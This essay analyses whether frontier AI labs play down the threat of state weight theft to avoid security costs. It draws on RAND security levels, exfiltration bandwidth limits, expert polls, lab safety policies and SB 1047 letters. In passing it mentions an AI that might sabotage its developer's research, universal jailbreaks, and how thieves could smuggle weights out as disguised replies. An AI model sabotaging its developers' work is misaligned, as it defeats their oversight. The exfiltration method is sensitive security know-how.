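Limiting each customer separately wouldn't stop a thief who controlled the server, because the thief could disguise pieces of the weights as ordinary replies to many accounts of their own. RAND's example limit for SL3 is 100 tokens a second per login. At that speed, sending two terabytes would take more than 150 years through one account but only 58 days through 1,000. Similarly, if ten data centres each held a copy of the weights and had their own limit, a thief inside all ten could take a tenth of the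 file from each.

The next table applies different limits to the same two-terabyte model.

| Limit on data leaving | Kilobytes a second | Tokens a second | Time to steal the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide enough for theft in 60 days | 386 | 96,000 | 60 days |
| Narrow enough to make theft take a year | 63 | 16,000 | 1 year |
| RAND's SL5 limit for an isolated network | 19 | 4,800 | 40 months |
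| RAND's SL4 example of 5% a year | 3.2 | 790 | 20 years |

RAND's SL4 example would support about 16 users at 50 tokens a second. RAND calls for more research before anyone sets the number, and Thiergart and colleagues don't specify their own threshold.

But a thief might not need the whole file. RAND warns that a model can still perform decently when each weight is stored in only four bits, and that a quarter of the weights of some models might be enough to provide dangerous capabilities. It therefore advises labs to assume that the useful part is at most a tenth the size of the file. On that assumption, the limit meant to hold for a year would hold for only about five weeks.

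Larger models help the defender because a lab can allow more output for the same protection. Dean forecast weights of eight terabytes by December 2026, which would allow four times as much. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing a model's intermediate reasoning from its replies, or keeping the systems that need the most data inside the enclave. These methods suit internal research, where the lab decides what has to leave, but they don't help much when replies to customers make up most of the outgoing data.

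A public service would need some other way to stop an intruder from reading the weights. One candidate is confidential computing, in which special hardware protects data even while a program is using it. RAND's interviewees overwhelmingly supported it, but the GPU version was not ready for production in mid-2024.

### Prices, slowdowns and missing budgets

In his essay for IFP, Nevo estimates that government-owned SL5 data centres would cost "tens of billions". This figure covers construction of the full-scale sites and doesn't separate the cost of security from what data centres of that size would cost anyway. The additional cost of stopping a state could therefore be much smaller. The government would also own the sites, so a lab would have less reason to worry about the cost than the total suggests.

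RAND's staffing figures allow a rough estimate of the payroll for SL4. If 100 security specialists each cost $500,000 a year, a figure assumed here for illustration, the team costs $50 million a year. A lab with billions of dollars in revenue could afford that, so the payroll is a weak explanation for why a frontier lab might dispute the threat.

Lost time, which Brundage considers the main burden, is a more plausible reason. Suppose a lab is three months ahead of a rival that works at the same speed. If security slowed the lab's research by 10 per cent, the rival would catch up in 30 months, and if it slowed research by half, in six. Whether a lab can tolerate SL4 depends heavily on the size of the slowdown, which nobody seems to have measured. RAND's 2024 study and the SL5 Standard contain no measured slowdown, and neither Nevo nor Thiergart cites a lab's actual security budget. A lab could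 move one research team onto an isolated network and compare the team's output before and after, but it would have little reason to publish the result.

The evidence here is informed opinion rather than measurement. In the conference talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) argued that dividing up information as strictly as most US government programmes do would bring "prohibitive productivity costs". Thiergart added that government clearances would take too long, that few leading engineers would move to a data centre in the desert, and that labs could not easily replace the many technical staff who are not US citizens. Thiergart also did not know whether a lab could keep running its models for users at SL5. These judgements carry some weight because Thiergart is trying to persuade labs to prepare for SL5, but they are one person's impressions, offered as reasons to design new methods, such as a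 vetting system suited to the industry.

Thiergart also thought that SL5, unlike SL4 and lower levels, would need industry and government to work together. If so, the cost motive may be strongest at SL4, because the defences are already expensive and a lab is more likely to have to pay for them itself.

Labs could postpone much of the burden by preparing the defences without switching them on. Nevo argues that developing the tools would not in itself slow anyone down. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* says the group aims to let labs activate SL5 within three to six months of deciding to. Researchers could keep working at today's pace until then. But someone would still have to decide that the threat had become serious enough, and a lab in a close race would have a strong reason to delay that decision.

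The claim that SL5 is impossible has become harder to defend since 2024. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) proposes SL5 sites that run finished models but do not train them. The sites would use devices that let data flow in only one direction, and mathematical proofs that critical components behave as intended. RAND's researchers argue that proven technology is enough to build such a site today, although they still recommend detailed design work and prototypes first. The sites would have few outside connections, fixed software and tight limits on entry. RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, and accepts that these constraints make them unsuitable for many other uses. A lab can therefore still argue that nobody knows how to train a model or serve the public at SL5.

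Protecting know-how would probably disrupt work more than protecting weights would. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues explain that a lab can lock up a file, but its techniques are spread across documents, conversations and people's memories. The lowest two security levels would be a minimal burden, and a lab could probably reach the third and still be recognizable as a company. At the top two, it might have to restrict its researchers' travel and communication. As with weights, the burden rises most steeply where the defences are meant to stop states.

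### What RAND's experts disagreed about

Many of the 32 people RAND interviewed for its 2024 study knew these trade-offs first-hand. Fourteen held senior jobs at frontier AI companies, eight of them in security, and another four had previously worked at frontier organisations. The rest were six government security specialists, six experts from the security industry and two experts on insider threats.

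The interviewed experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2, differed over the details of SL3, and disagreed more deeply about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Either view could save a lab money by making SL4 or SL5 seem pointless.

The most controversial measures at SL4 and SL5 were the ones that experts expected to do the most harm to productivity, collaboration and culture. Perhaps people who would have to live with these measures persuaded themselves that the measures were unnecessary. But burdensome measures also deserve more debate. Requiring laptops to lock their screens needs little debate, because it is hardly a burden even if it turns out to be useless.

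Supporters and opponents of limits on outgoing data may have been picturing different systems. Supporters told RAND that such limits were extremely useful and would barely affect legitimate work, while opponents called them both ineffective and severely harmful. In the bandwidth example, a tight limit on a research server stops a thief and affects almost nobody else, but a limit loose enough for the customers of a service with 10 million users is also loose enough for a thief. This could explain why the people who find the limits burdensome also find them useless. Without such an explanation, that pattern would suggest biased judgement, because how well a measure works is a separate question from how much of a burden it is.

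Experts also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted on cutting the number to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. RAND's summary doesn't separate the objectors' doubts about the threat from their doubts about the cost.

Cost cannot easily explain all the disagreement, because the experts also differed over which attacks were possible, especially those outside ordinary hacking. Side-channel attacks, for example, extract secrets from signals such as a machine's radio emissions or response time. RAND notes that some of these methods get little academic study or are used by only a few attackers, so even people with no budget at stake could disagree about them.

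The experts did agree that insiders were a serious danger and deserved a major effort. That counts against the idea that compliance costs strongly influenced their views, since protecting against insiders includes background checks and monitoring of their own colleagues. Their support for confidential computing is weaker evidence. The technology was immature, but it promised to protect the weights without taking access away from many researchers, so even someone with a strong motive to avoid compliance costs might have supported it.

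RAND's method also makes the interviews hard to use as a test of motive. One question asked what experts would most advocate, "taking into account both the security benefits and the costs", so an expert might have left out a measure they considered effective but too expensive. RAND encouraged experts to comment on the attack ratings they thought were wrong, which helped to find errors but was a poor way to measure how common each opinion was. It also discarded ratings that contradicted existing evidence, such as a claim that a certain class of attacker could not carry out an attack that its members had already carried out.

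RAND's account of the disagreements doesn't identify who held which view, so readers can't compare lab employees with the other interviewees. The interviews therefore cannot show whether working for a lab made people doubt the threat or the defences.

With so few people, even a full breakdown would be weak evidence. For example, seven of the 14 lab employees might have thought SL3 was enough, compared with one of the six government specialists. If employer made no difference, chance alone would still produce a gap at least that large in the same direction about 19 per cent of the time. The government specialists may also know of secret attacks that lab employees have never heard about, so a real gap could just as easily come from different information as from financial interest. Comparing security staff and research managers at the same lab, after giving both groups the same classified briefing,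 would be more revealing.

### The workshop polls

The polls in Dean's forecast are more directly about what companies will do. In November 2024, 27 of the 30 participants at an AI security workshop in Berkeley responded to three statements.

| Statement | Agree | Neutral | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| A state will most likely steal frontier weights from a US company before 2030 | 21 | 4 | 2 |
| No AI company will voluntarily and successfully reach SL5 for its weights unless the law requires or strongly encourages it and the US government helps | 17 | 5 | 5 |
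| If the government made AI security its top defence priority, with over $100 billion, a whole frontier project could reach SL5 in under six months | 6 | 6 | 15 |

The answers to the third statement suggest that money is not the only obstacle. Most participants doubted that SL5 could be reached in six months even with an enormous budget, which fits the long lead times for buildings and chips in the SL5 Standard.

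A second session in January 2025 had only ten participants. On average, they gave a 41.5 per cent chance that OpenAI's planned Stargate cluster, or one of similar size, would meet SL5 before 2028. They also gave a 51 per cent chance that 200 top researchers on a US government project would include at least one spy or coerced person, even if the project selected its staff to avoid this. If they are right, vetting may fail no matter how much a lab spends on it.

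Both polls are unpublished and come from sessions at FAR.Labs, a workspace for AI safety researchers. People who choose to attend an AI security workshop probably worry about theft more than most engineers do, and some may earn their living from preventing it. The samples are also small. Even if the 27 people had been a random sample of security professionals, the 63 per cent who agreed with the second statement would be consistent with true support of about 44 to 78 per cent.

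The second statement comes closest to the claim about cost, but it combines companies' willingness with their ability. One participant might have agreed because companies would refuse to pay for SL5, and another because no company could vet its staff without a government's help.

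## Published policies of frontier labs on state attackers

Most frontier labs publish a safety policy that states which precautions they will take once a model has particular dangerous abilities. These policies are better evidence about the cost motive than speeches are, because a company that promises to keep out foreign intelligence services has also promised to pay for the security this requires. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023, and Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar ones.

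Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has the longest documented revision history, with nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026. Most came with a published explanation of what changed.

### Who ASL-3 was meant to stop

Early versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which don't line up with RAND's SL numbers. ASL-2 security was meant to stop most opportunistic attackers. ASL-3 was for more dangerous models, such as one that could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon.

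Under the 2023 version, ASL-3 security had to make non-state attackers unlikely to steal the weights and states unable to steal them without significant expense. In October 2024, version 2.0 specified which attackers the standard covered. As of May 2025, the list included activist hackers, organised criminals, terrorists, corporate spies, Anthropic's own employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques such as mass phishing. It excluded state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, for instance with a new chain of software exploits or by recruiting an employee. It also excluded about ten non-state groups with state-level resources.

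Anthropic scoped out state attackers because it expected further testing to confirm that the model "would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm". A government that can mount such an attack presumably has its own weapons scientists, and would learn little from a model whose main danger is that it can help novices build weapons.

The argument is sound for the danger it addresses. But a state might want the weights for cyberattacks or to save years of development, and a list built around novices with weapons doesn't cover those motives. Version 2.2 listed sophisticated cyberattacks only as a capability that needed further study.

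The exclusion was also meant to lapse as models improved. In March 2025, version 2.1 added a threshold for models that could substantially help the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state, and Anthropic expected such models to need ASL-4. A model that could dramatically accelerate AI progress would need at least ASL-4 security, which Anthropic described as protection against theft by "state-level adversaries". These provisions make it unlikely that Anthropic wanted a permanent excuse. But the promise required no spending in 2025, because no model had reached either threshold and Anthropic had not yet worked out what ASL-4 contained.

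### Employees with access to the weights

In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed ASL-3 further in version 2.2. Until then it had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new version excluded all state-compromised insiders, and all "sophisticated" insiders whether or not a state was involved.

A footnote defines a sophisticated insider as one who has standing access to the systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. The standard left out these insiders, who are the employees best placed to steal the weights, but still covered "basic" insider risk from employees with no such access. RAND's SL3, by comparison, is supposed to stop insiders.

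Anthropic gave two reasons in its changelog. The weapons danger arises when many people can use an unguarded model, which is more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak (a trick that gets any user past a model's safeguards) than through theft. Few employees could steal the weights, so they add little to the risk. The other danger that called for ASL-3 was a model able to replace an entry-level researcher, where the worry was that the AI itself might sabotage the company's work, which requires no theft.

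The first reason is weaker than it looks, because a single thief who published the weights would give everyone a model without safeguards. The small number of possible thieves therefore matters less than the chance that one of them does this. Anthropic did not publish an estimate of that chance.

Anthropic narrowed the standard in the same month that it first put ASL-3 safeguards into effect, just as the standard was about to bind. The timing invites suspicion that the company was trying to avoid an expense, but it would also fit a company that had read its own promise closely for the first time because it was about to be held to it. Anthropic (2026) describes the change on its updates page as a "minor revision" to a footnote. The change in wording was minor, but the change in coverage was less so, since a spy service would naturally start with the people who already have access.

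Outsiders have also argued over whether Anthropic meets what is left of the standard. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a post on an AI safety forum, notes that ASL-3 covers corporate spies. Amazon and Google run Claude in their data centres, and the post argues that espionage teams from either company could extract the weights without much difficulty, though at great risk to the company's business and reputation. If so, Anthropic was in breach, but much depends on whether a cloud provider's staff count as corporate spies, whom the policy covers, or as insiders with access, whom it excludes. The post's author objected mainly that Anthropic's practice did not match its written policy, and did not think the choice especially reckless.

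### From requirement to recommendation

Anthropic completely rewrote its policy in version 3.0, in February 2026. It separated what it would do regardless of its competitors from what it thought the whole industry should do, and moved protection against states into the second group. The table compares the last version before the rewrite with version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026.

| Ability of the model | Required by version 2.2 | Anthropic's own plan in version 3.4 | Recommended for the industry in version 3.4 |
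|---|---|---|---|
| Helps people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | ASL-3 security, against non-state thieves | Keep or improve ASL-3 | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
| Helps expert teams develop new weapons | ASL-4 expected, for models that help state programmes | At least ASL-3, applied to more uses of the model | Roughly SL4 |
| Dramatically accelerates AI research | At least ASL-4 security, against state thieves | Ambitious security research, central logs of AI development, published risk reports | Roughly SL4, against teams backed by the most capable states |

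In the right-hand column, Anthropic takes the threat from states seriously. For automated AI research, it wants developers to make a strong argument that nobody, including people backed by "top-tier states", will become significantly more able to cause a catastrophe by stealing the weights. It wants the defences to match the strongest plausible attacker who is not bound by a credible safety regime. Companies and countries inside such a regime would not have to defend against theft by each other, so a treaty could partly replace the guards and shielded rooms.

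Anthropic writes of these recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It mainly argues that the risk to society depends on every developer. If a careful lab paused to build defences while others continued, the labs with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful lab would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for.

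Anthropic (2026) also discussed cost when it announced the rewritten policy. It said it had met ASL-3 alone and "at reasonable costs", but that this might not remain true at higher levels, where the measures in the old policy "might prove outright impossible" without collective action. It quoted RAND's 2024 assessment of SL5 as an example.

The illustration does not fit the commitment very well, because Anthropic recommends roughly SL4. A better argument would have been that SL4 is probably achievable in time, but that a lab in a close race might not survive the loss of research it would require. Anthropic came close to making this argument about the burden of compliance when it complained of requirements that are "very hard to meet unilaterally".

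Anthropic considered defining ASL-4 so that compliance would be easy, but rejected this because it would undermine the spirit of the policy. It had never published the contents of ASL-4, so few outsiders could have shown that a weak version broke a promise, which would have made this option attractive to a company trying to hide a retreat.

### The incentive not to declare a threshold

Williams and Freund, writing for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, report a further justification for the rewrite. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold would have triggered very costly security measures or even a pause in development. This gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare it, which could have misled outsiders about the risk.

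This is the closest the policies come to acknowledging the cost motive. However, the finding that would trigger the expense was about how capable the models were, not whether foreign spies were targeting them, and recognising an incentive is different from admitting to having acted on it.

*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by someone who helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023, describes them as intended to be "forcing functions": if a company had said in writing that it was unsafe to train a model without certain protections, it would hurry to build them. The policies create this pressure by making the expense unavoidable once a model reaches a certain level. As a side effect, they also give the company a reason to decide that the model has not reached that level.

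Critics disputed both the change and the account of what the old policy had promised. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argued that it broke promises that many people had relied on in making important decisions. Anthropic's defenders could point to an escape clause in the 2023 version, which allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe. Version 2.0 broadened the clause to let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections. In that case, Anthropic would put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate. Williams and Freund conclude that the commitment to pause had always been conditional in principle, but that Anthropic gave the impression it was binding and did not correct people who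 believed this.

Their first reaction to version 3.0 was negative, but it softened as they studied it. They accept that the collective action problem is real, note that Anthropic kept every protection already in place, and prefer an honest statement of limits to a promise the company would not keep. But they argue that Anthropic could have made further commitments without giving up much, such as minimum staffing or spending for its safety goals. They also argue that if only regulation can solve the problem, then by its own logic Anthropic should have been pushing harder for regulation.

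The suggestion about minimum spending helps in judging motive. A lab that feared only the delay from SL4 could still promise to hire 100 security specialists, because extra staff need not slow its researchers. If a lab declines to commit even to that, this suggests that it either wants to keep control of its budget or believes that fixed numbers go out of date. Anthropic gave the second reason for dropping its detailed lists of controls, which it found "overly rigid".

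Some conditional promises remain in an appendix. If Anthropic has a clear lead in building a "highly capable" model, one past the threshold for automated AI research, it will delay as long as necessary to make the strong safety argument it recommends to others. If all its relevant competitors can make such an argument, Anthropic will match them, delaying if necessary. These two promises apply only when keeping them would not make Anthropic fall behind its competitors. If a single competitor adopts a better protection, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, provided it can do so at a comparable or lower cost, but will not necessarily delay.

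### The threshold Anthropic met in November 2026

Anthropic reached the critical point in the policy less than nine months after the rewrite. The threshold for automated AI research is met if a model can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive price. It is also met if the company comes to "observe or expect" AI progress at double its normal rate, plausibly because of automation and with further acceleration likely.

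*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces the wording across three versions of the filing for Anthropic's stock market listing. On 26 October, the company cautioned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November, it added in the amended prospectus that this had already occurred and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November, Anthropic wrote that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold by itself, though it was uncertain about this. The next day, it wrote that it had met the threshold. The evidence from current models was not decisive, and Anthropic based this conclusion on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

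The decision had been close for months. In August Anthropic put the acceleration below the threshold of a factor of two. METR, a non-profit evaluator that saw the unredacted report, calculated 1.97 from Anthropic's own figures. METR thought it plausible that the company had crossed the threshold by mid-July, although most of the researchers involved at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it had not. When a measurement is this close to the threshold, an expensive duty triggered by crossing it could easily influence the decision.

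By November, Anthropic's policy no longer contained this expensive requirement. Version 2.2 would have required Anthropic to protect any model that could dramatically accelerate AI progress from state thieves, unless it used the escape clause. Version 3.4 instead requires it to fund and complete "moonshot" research projects on unprecedented security against "the world's best-resourced attackers". Anthropic must also keep central logs of all critical AI development and use AI systems to search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by insiders. It must test its alignment and safeguards more thoroughly and publish progress reports, with outside review. Anthropic had launched the moonshot projects by April 2026.

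Anthropic removed the costly consequence of meeting the threshold and then declared the threshold met, which fits the company's account of its incentives. A simpler explanation also fits: the models improved a great deal between February and November, as they had every year before. We can't tell from one case which explanation is right. Either way, the declaration counts in favour of Anthropic's candour, since the company could have kept waiting for evidence from current models.

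Anthropic wrote in the filing that it was still "evaluating the implications" and would report further. The clearest statement on security came in a 30 November essay by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. The company had delayed pretraining, the longest and most expensive stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the purpose was to "improve the security guarding its model weights and the quality of its alignment". Anthropic was also moving more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to safety-related projects. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Amodei might extend the delay if progress by January was not good enough.

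In his essay, Amodei attributed the delay to a wish for "a higher standard of safety", not to any particular incident. If no theft or near miss prompted the delay, the company bore the cost of guarding against a threat it had inferred. A company driven by cost would find that kind of threat the easiest to dismiss.

What matters most to a lab is its lead, and a six-week delay uses up nearly half the lead over a competitor three months behind. Not all of the delay was for security, because Anthropic was also working on alignment, and nobody outside the company knows how the time was divided. The delay was also a smaller burden than SL4, which would slow research for as long as it was in force. But Anthropic did act alone on something it had told others it could not promise to do alone.

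Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that Amodei's same essay called for rules that would block the training or deployment of models past certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. A lab that is kept from making those improvements mainly by competition would want such a rule.

### What Anthropic told investors

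A company selling shares to the public in the United States has to describe the main risks to its business, and investors can sue if the description is materially misleading. Companies usually have an incentive to play down threats, but leaving an attacker out of a filing can make a company liable, so it has a reason to mention even threats it thinks are remote.

Anthropic warns in its filing that state-backed actors could put pressure on its staff, according to Constantin's article. An employee under such pressure is a state-compromised insider, a category Anthropic excluded from ASL-3 in May 2025. The filing doesn't contradict that policy, but only the policy would have required defences. *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) lists cyber threats, export controls and lost access to markets among the filing's China-related risks. Anthropic also warns in the filing that tighter AI regulation in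 the West could let competitors in less regulated regions innovate and grow faster.

Anthropic also disclosed in the prospectus that it had delayed pretraining a new base model for over a month to strengthen its safeguards against weight theft, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). This may be the delay that Amodei announced on 30 November. The company added that its safety measures might slow its progress against competitors and affect its revenue growth. Here the liability rules make the statement more believable, because a company has little to gain from inventing a delay that might deter investors.

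Anthropic seems to have enough money for stronger security. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that the company had $131 billion left of the $141 billion it had raised. A team of 100 security specialists might cost $50 million a year, less than a twentieth of one per cent of what remained. A delay could cost more than the team. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was $16.8 billion, or about $7.7 billion every six weeks. If a six-week delay cost the company just 1 per cent of that $7.7 billion, it would lose $77 million, more than the team's cost for a year. Mowshowitz also reads the filing as a plan to have AI improve AI, in which Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. A company with that plan would see slower research as a threat to its survival.

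Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays down both the danger of AI and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, to sound like a normal business. He reads it as saying that Anthropic would not slow the frontier by itself. Within five weeks Anthropic had announced the six-week delay, so it was apparently prepared to do more than it had told investors. A policy written for regulators and safety researchers might well overstate what a company is prepared to do.

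Anthropic's legal form gives it some room to absorb these costs. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people affected by its conduct. The directors could justify an expensive defence against foreign spies on those grounds, so they cannot plausibly claim that their duty to shareholders forbids it.

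### Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind cautioned in the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework, in May 2024, that strong security measures could slow innovation. The February 2025 version used RAND's scale and recommended different security levels for different abilities, rising to about SL4 for models that could automate AI research. Google DeepMind offered these as recommendations for the whole field, because such protections lose much of their value if only some developers adopt them. Anthropic reached much the same position a year later. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework, from April 2026, starts from SL2 and adds protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state actors. This covers attackers up to roughly OC3, but not a state operation aimed at Google.

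OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, ties security to how dangerous a model is. Models with "High" capability need a specified set of controls. If a model in development reaches "Critical" capability, OpenAI promises to halt work on it until the company has specified sufficient safeguards. The framework therefore leaves its highest level of protection undefined, much like Anthropic's ASL-4. OpenAI also reserves the right to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

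Meta, for years the most prominent American developer of open-weight models, made cost an explicit limit on security. Under its Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, only a small number of experts would have access to a model that reached the "critical" level, and Meta would protect the model against hacking and theft as far as was technically feasible and commercially practicable. Read literally, this allows Meta to decline to stop a state from stealing a model because the defence would be bad for business, without having to dispute that the state is trying or that it could be stopped.

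xAI, the developer of Grok, set its sights lower. In its framework of August 2025 it aimed for security sufficient to prevent a motivated non-state actor from stealing critical information about its models. It scoped states out by naming only the attackers it meant to stop.

The policies set similar limits in different ways, and the similarity is hard to interpret. Anthropic and the other four companies compete with one another, so they share a motive to limit security costs. But they also read the same RAND report, and many of them modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's. If one company excluded state attackers for a good reason, others may have copied the exclusion without thinking much about either the threat or the expense.

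### Lab staff who worked on the SL5 Standard

The SL5 Standard, which covers the attackers that most of these policies leave out, lists security chiefs and engineers from frontier labs among its contributors. These contributors did not necessarily endorse the draft, and some may have objected to much of it. Their involvement also does not commit their employers to adopting it.

Even so, a company that thought top-priority state operations were imaginary would have little reason to let its senior security staff spend time on them. Their help is only weak evidence that the company would pay for the result, because a few days of an engineer's time costs almost nothing. Security staff also stand to gain a larger department if the threat is more serious, and they may believe in it more firmly than the executives who set the pace of research.

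### What the wording can reveal about motive

None of these documents denies that states want frontier models or could steal them. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard and xAI's framework exclude targeted state operations from their scope. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy and Google DeepMind's 2025 framework treat the problem as one for the whole industry, and Anthropic adds that the highest levels of security would need a government's help. Meta objects in advance to the cost. If "disputing the threat" means denying it, the published policies are evidence against the claim that labs dispute it because of compliance costs.

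The policies are more troubling on a broader reading of the cost motive, in which companies avoid the expense in whatever way is easiest. Anthropic has never had a standard in force that required it to stop a state operation aimed at its weights, but its reason has changed. In 2024 the reason was that the models were of little use to a state, in 2025 that theft by insiders added little to the danger, and by 2026 that no company could bear the burden alone. When the reasons for a position change but the position doesn't, it is often a sign that the position rests on something else.

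The same pattern has an innocent explanation. Anthropic's first reason depended on how capable its models were, so it was bound to stop applying as they improved, and the company dropped it without being forced to. It could have kept claiming that Claude was no help to a weapons programme or to AI research. Instead, it recommended roughly SL4 for models that could help with either, admitted that it would not promise this alone, and announced within the year that the relevant threshold had been met. These statements went against its interest, which makes it hard to believe that the company is refusing to acknowledge the threat. It may well be unwilling to bear the cost unless its competitors do too.

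Published policies are poor evidence of a lab's motives. Lawyers, security staff and executives all edit them, and several people may have accepted the same sentence for different reasons. The best example is Anthropic's exclusion of insiders in May 2025. The changelog would read the same whether or not cost was the motive. It was the motive if Anthropic's staff worked out the cost of guarding against their own engineers before they found that such engineers hardly affected the risk, but not if they did the risk analysis first.

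## Industry letters on California's SB 1047

In February 2024 the California state senator Scott Wiener introduced Senate Bill 1047, which would have made developers of the most expensive AI models take precautions against catastrophes, including protecting those models from attackers as capable as foreign intelligence services. Companies, investors and trade groups wrote public letters about the bill for months, so it is the best-documented test of whether security costs lead companies to dispute the threat from foreign states. If costs have that effect, some of the letters should deny that states want the models or could steal them.

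### The clause on advanced persistent threats

The first version of SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), required a developer to put in place "administrative, technical, and physical cybersecurity protections" before training a model, including some to prevent theft of the weights. The protections had to suit the model's risks, "including from advanced persistent threats or other sophisticated actors".

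Security specialists use "advanced persistent threat" for an attacker with the skill and resources to get into an organisation's systems and stay there. They apply it mostly to hacking groups that work for governments. The bill's definition covers any adversary with sophisticated expertise and significant resources that can combine hacking, physical intrusion and deception to steal information or disrupt an organisation. It does not mention governments. A state-level attacker clearly fits, and a well-funded criminal gang might too.

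The clause changed twice. In June 2024 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) published a marked-up text that struck out the words about theft, inadvertent release and escape of the weights. This probably made little difference for developers, because the clause still required them to prevent "unauthorized access", and they still had to report any theft of weights within 72 hours. The same rewrite limited the duty to copies of the model that the developer controls. An open-weight developer would therefore have had to guard its weights before publishing them, but not the copies that other people downloaded.

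The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) requires only "reasonable" protections. It also sets a standard of "reasonable care" for several other duties, so legislators probably added the word as part of a general softening of the bill, not in response to any argument about spies.

The Senate passed the bill by 32 votes to 1 in May. After substantial amendments in August, the Assembly passed it by 48 to 16 and the Senate approved the new version by 30 to 9, according to Bustamante. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In the veto message, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the most expensive models, although smaller specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether companies used a model in high-risk settings. He did not mention the security clause, and he disagreed that California had no role in regulating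 AI's national security implications.

### What the clause would have cost

The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, if the computing cost more than $100 million at market prices. It also covered fine-tuned versions of those models if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. The Assembly committee estimated that the main threshold was roughly ten times the computing used to train any model that existed in June 2024. GPT-4, which reportedly cost $78 million to train, would also have fallen below the cost threshold. The bill would have applied to the next generation of models and the few companies able to train them.

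It is hard to say how much security those companies would have needed. The state could have cited RAND's SL4 as the standard, while a developer could have cited its competitors' practice, because the bill made the quality of other developers' protocols relevant, though not decisive, to whether a company had taken reasonable care. Dean estimated that no leading lab was above SL3 in December 2024. The clause might have required little that the labs were not already doing if a court had accepted the competitors' practice as reasonable, but meeting SL4 would have slowed research and cost perhaps $50 million a year for security staff.

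For a first violation, the state could seek a fine of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and for later ones up to 30 per cent. For a model that had just reached the bill's threshold, that is at most $10 million and then $30 million. Earlier drafts let the state seek these fines before any harm had occurred, but the final bill allowed them only if the violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The attorney general could still ask a court to order a developer to improve its security, and complying with an order to adopt SL4 would have cost far more than the fine.

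The clause also made it risky for a company to agree that states were a threat. It required protections appropriate to the risks, so a lab that told legislators foreign spies were after its models would have found it harder to defend weak security later. The cost motive depends on this link between accepting the threat and paying for defences.

### Investors, startups and open-weight developers

Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with investments in nearly 100 AI companies, objected to the cost of security. In a letter to Wiener on 2 August, the firm listed the required "administrative, technical, and physical cybersecurity protections" among duties it called "expensive and burdensome", especially for startups (Andreessen Horowitz, 2024). Its quotation from the bill stops before the words about advanced persistent threats, and the firm did not say whether a foreign government might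 try to steal a startup's model.

Most startups would not have had to pay for these protections. The $100 million threshold applied to the cost of computing for a single model, not to a company's total funding. The firm argued that the threshold was largely meaningless because several startups it had funded had raised more than that to train models. The June text placed the duties on "developers", who either trained a covered model themselves or fine-tuned one with at least 3 × 10^25 operations. A startup that made small changes to someone else's model would therefore have had no duties under the security clause, although the firm claimed that anyone who modified a covered model in any way would come under the law.

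To show how quickly the law's reach would grow, the firm counted three existing models above 3 × 10^25 operations: GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and Meta's Llama 3.1. But that threshold applied only to fine-tuning, and their developers had trained all three from scratch. The firm's argument about the future was better, because the computing used for leading models was growing about fourfold a year. The law would therefore have covered more companies, including some that still thought of themselves as startups.

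Elsewhere in the letter, Andreessen Horowitz warned about attackers. The bill required developers to be able to shut down their models, and the firm said hackers could exploit such a "kill switch" much like a backdoor in encryption. It also feared that competitors or "bad actors" could obtain audit reports through public records requests, though the final bill exempted the reports from those requests. The firm used attackers as an argument against the bill but didn't mention them when it discussed the clause meant to stop them. Advocates often choose their examples this way, so the omission is weak evidence that the firm doubted the threat.

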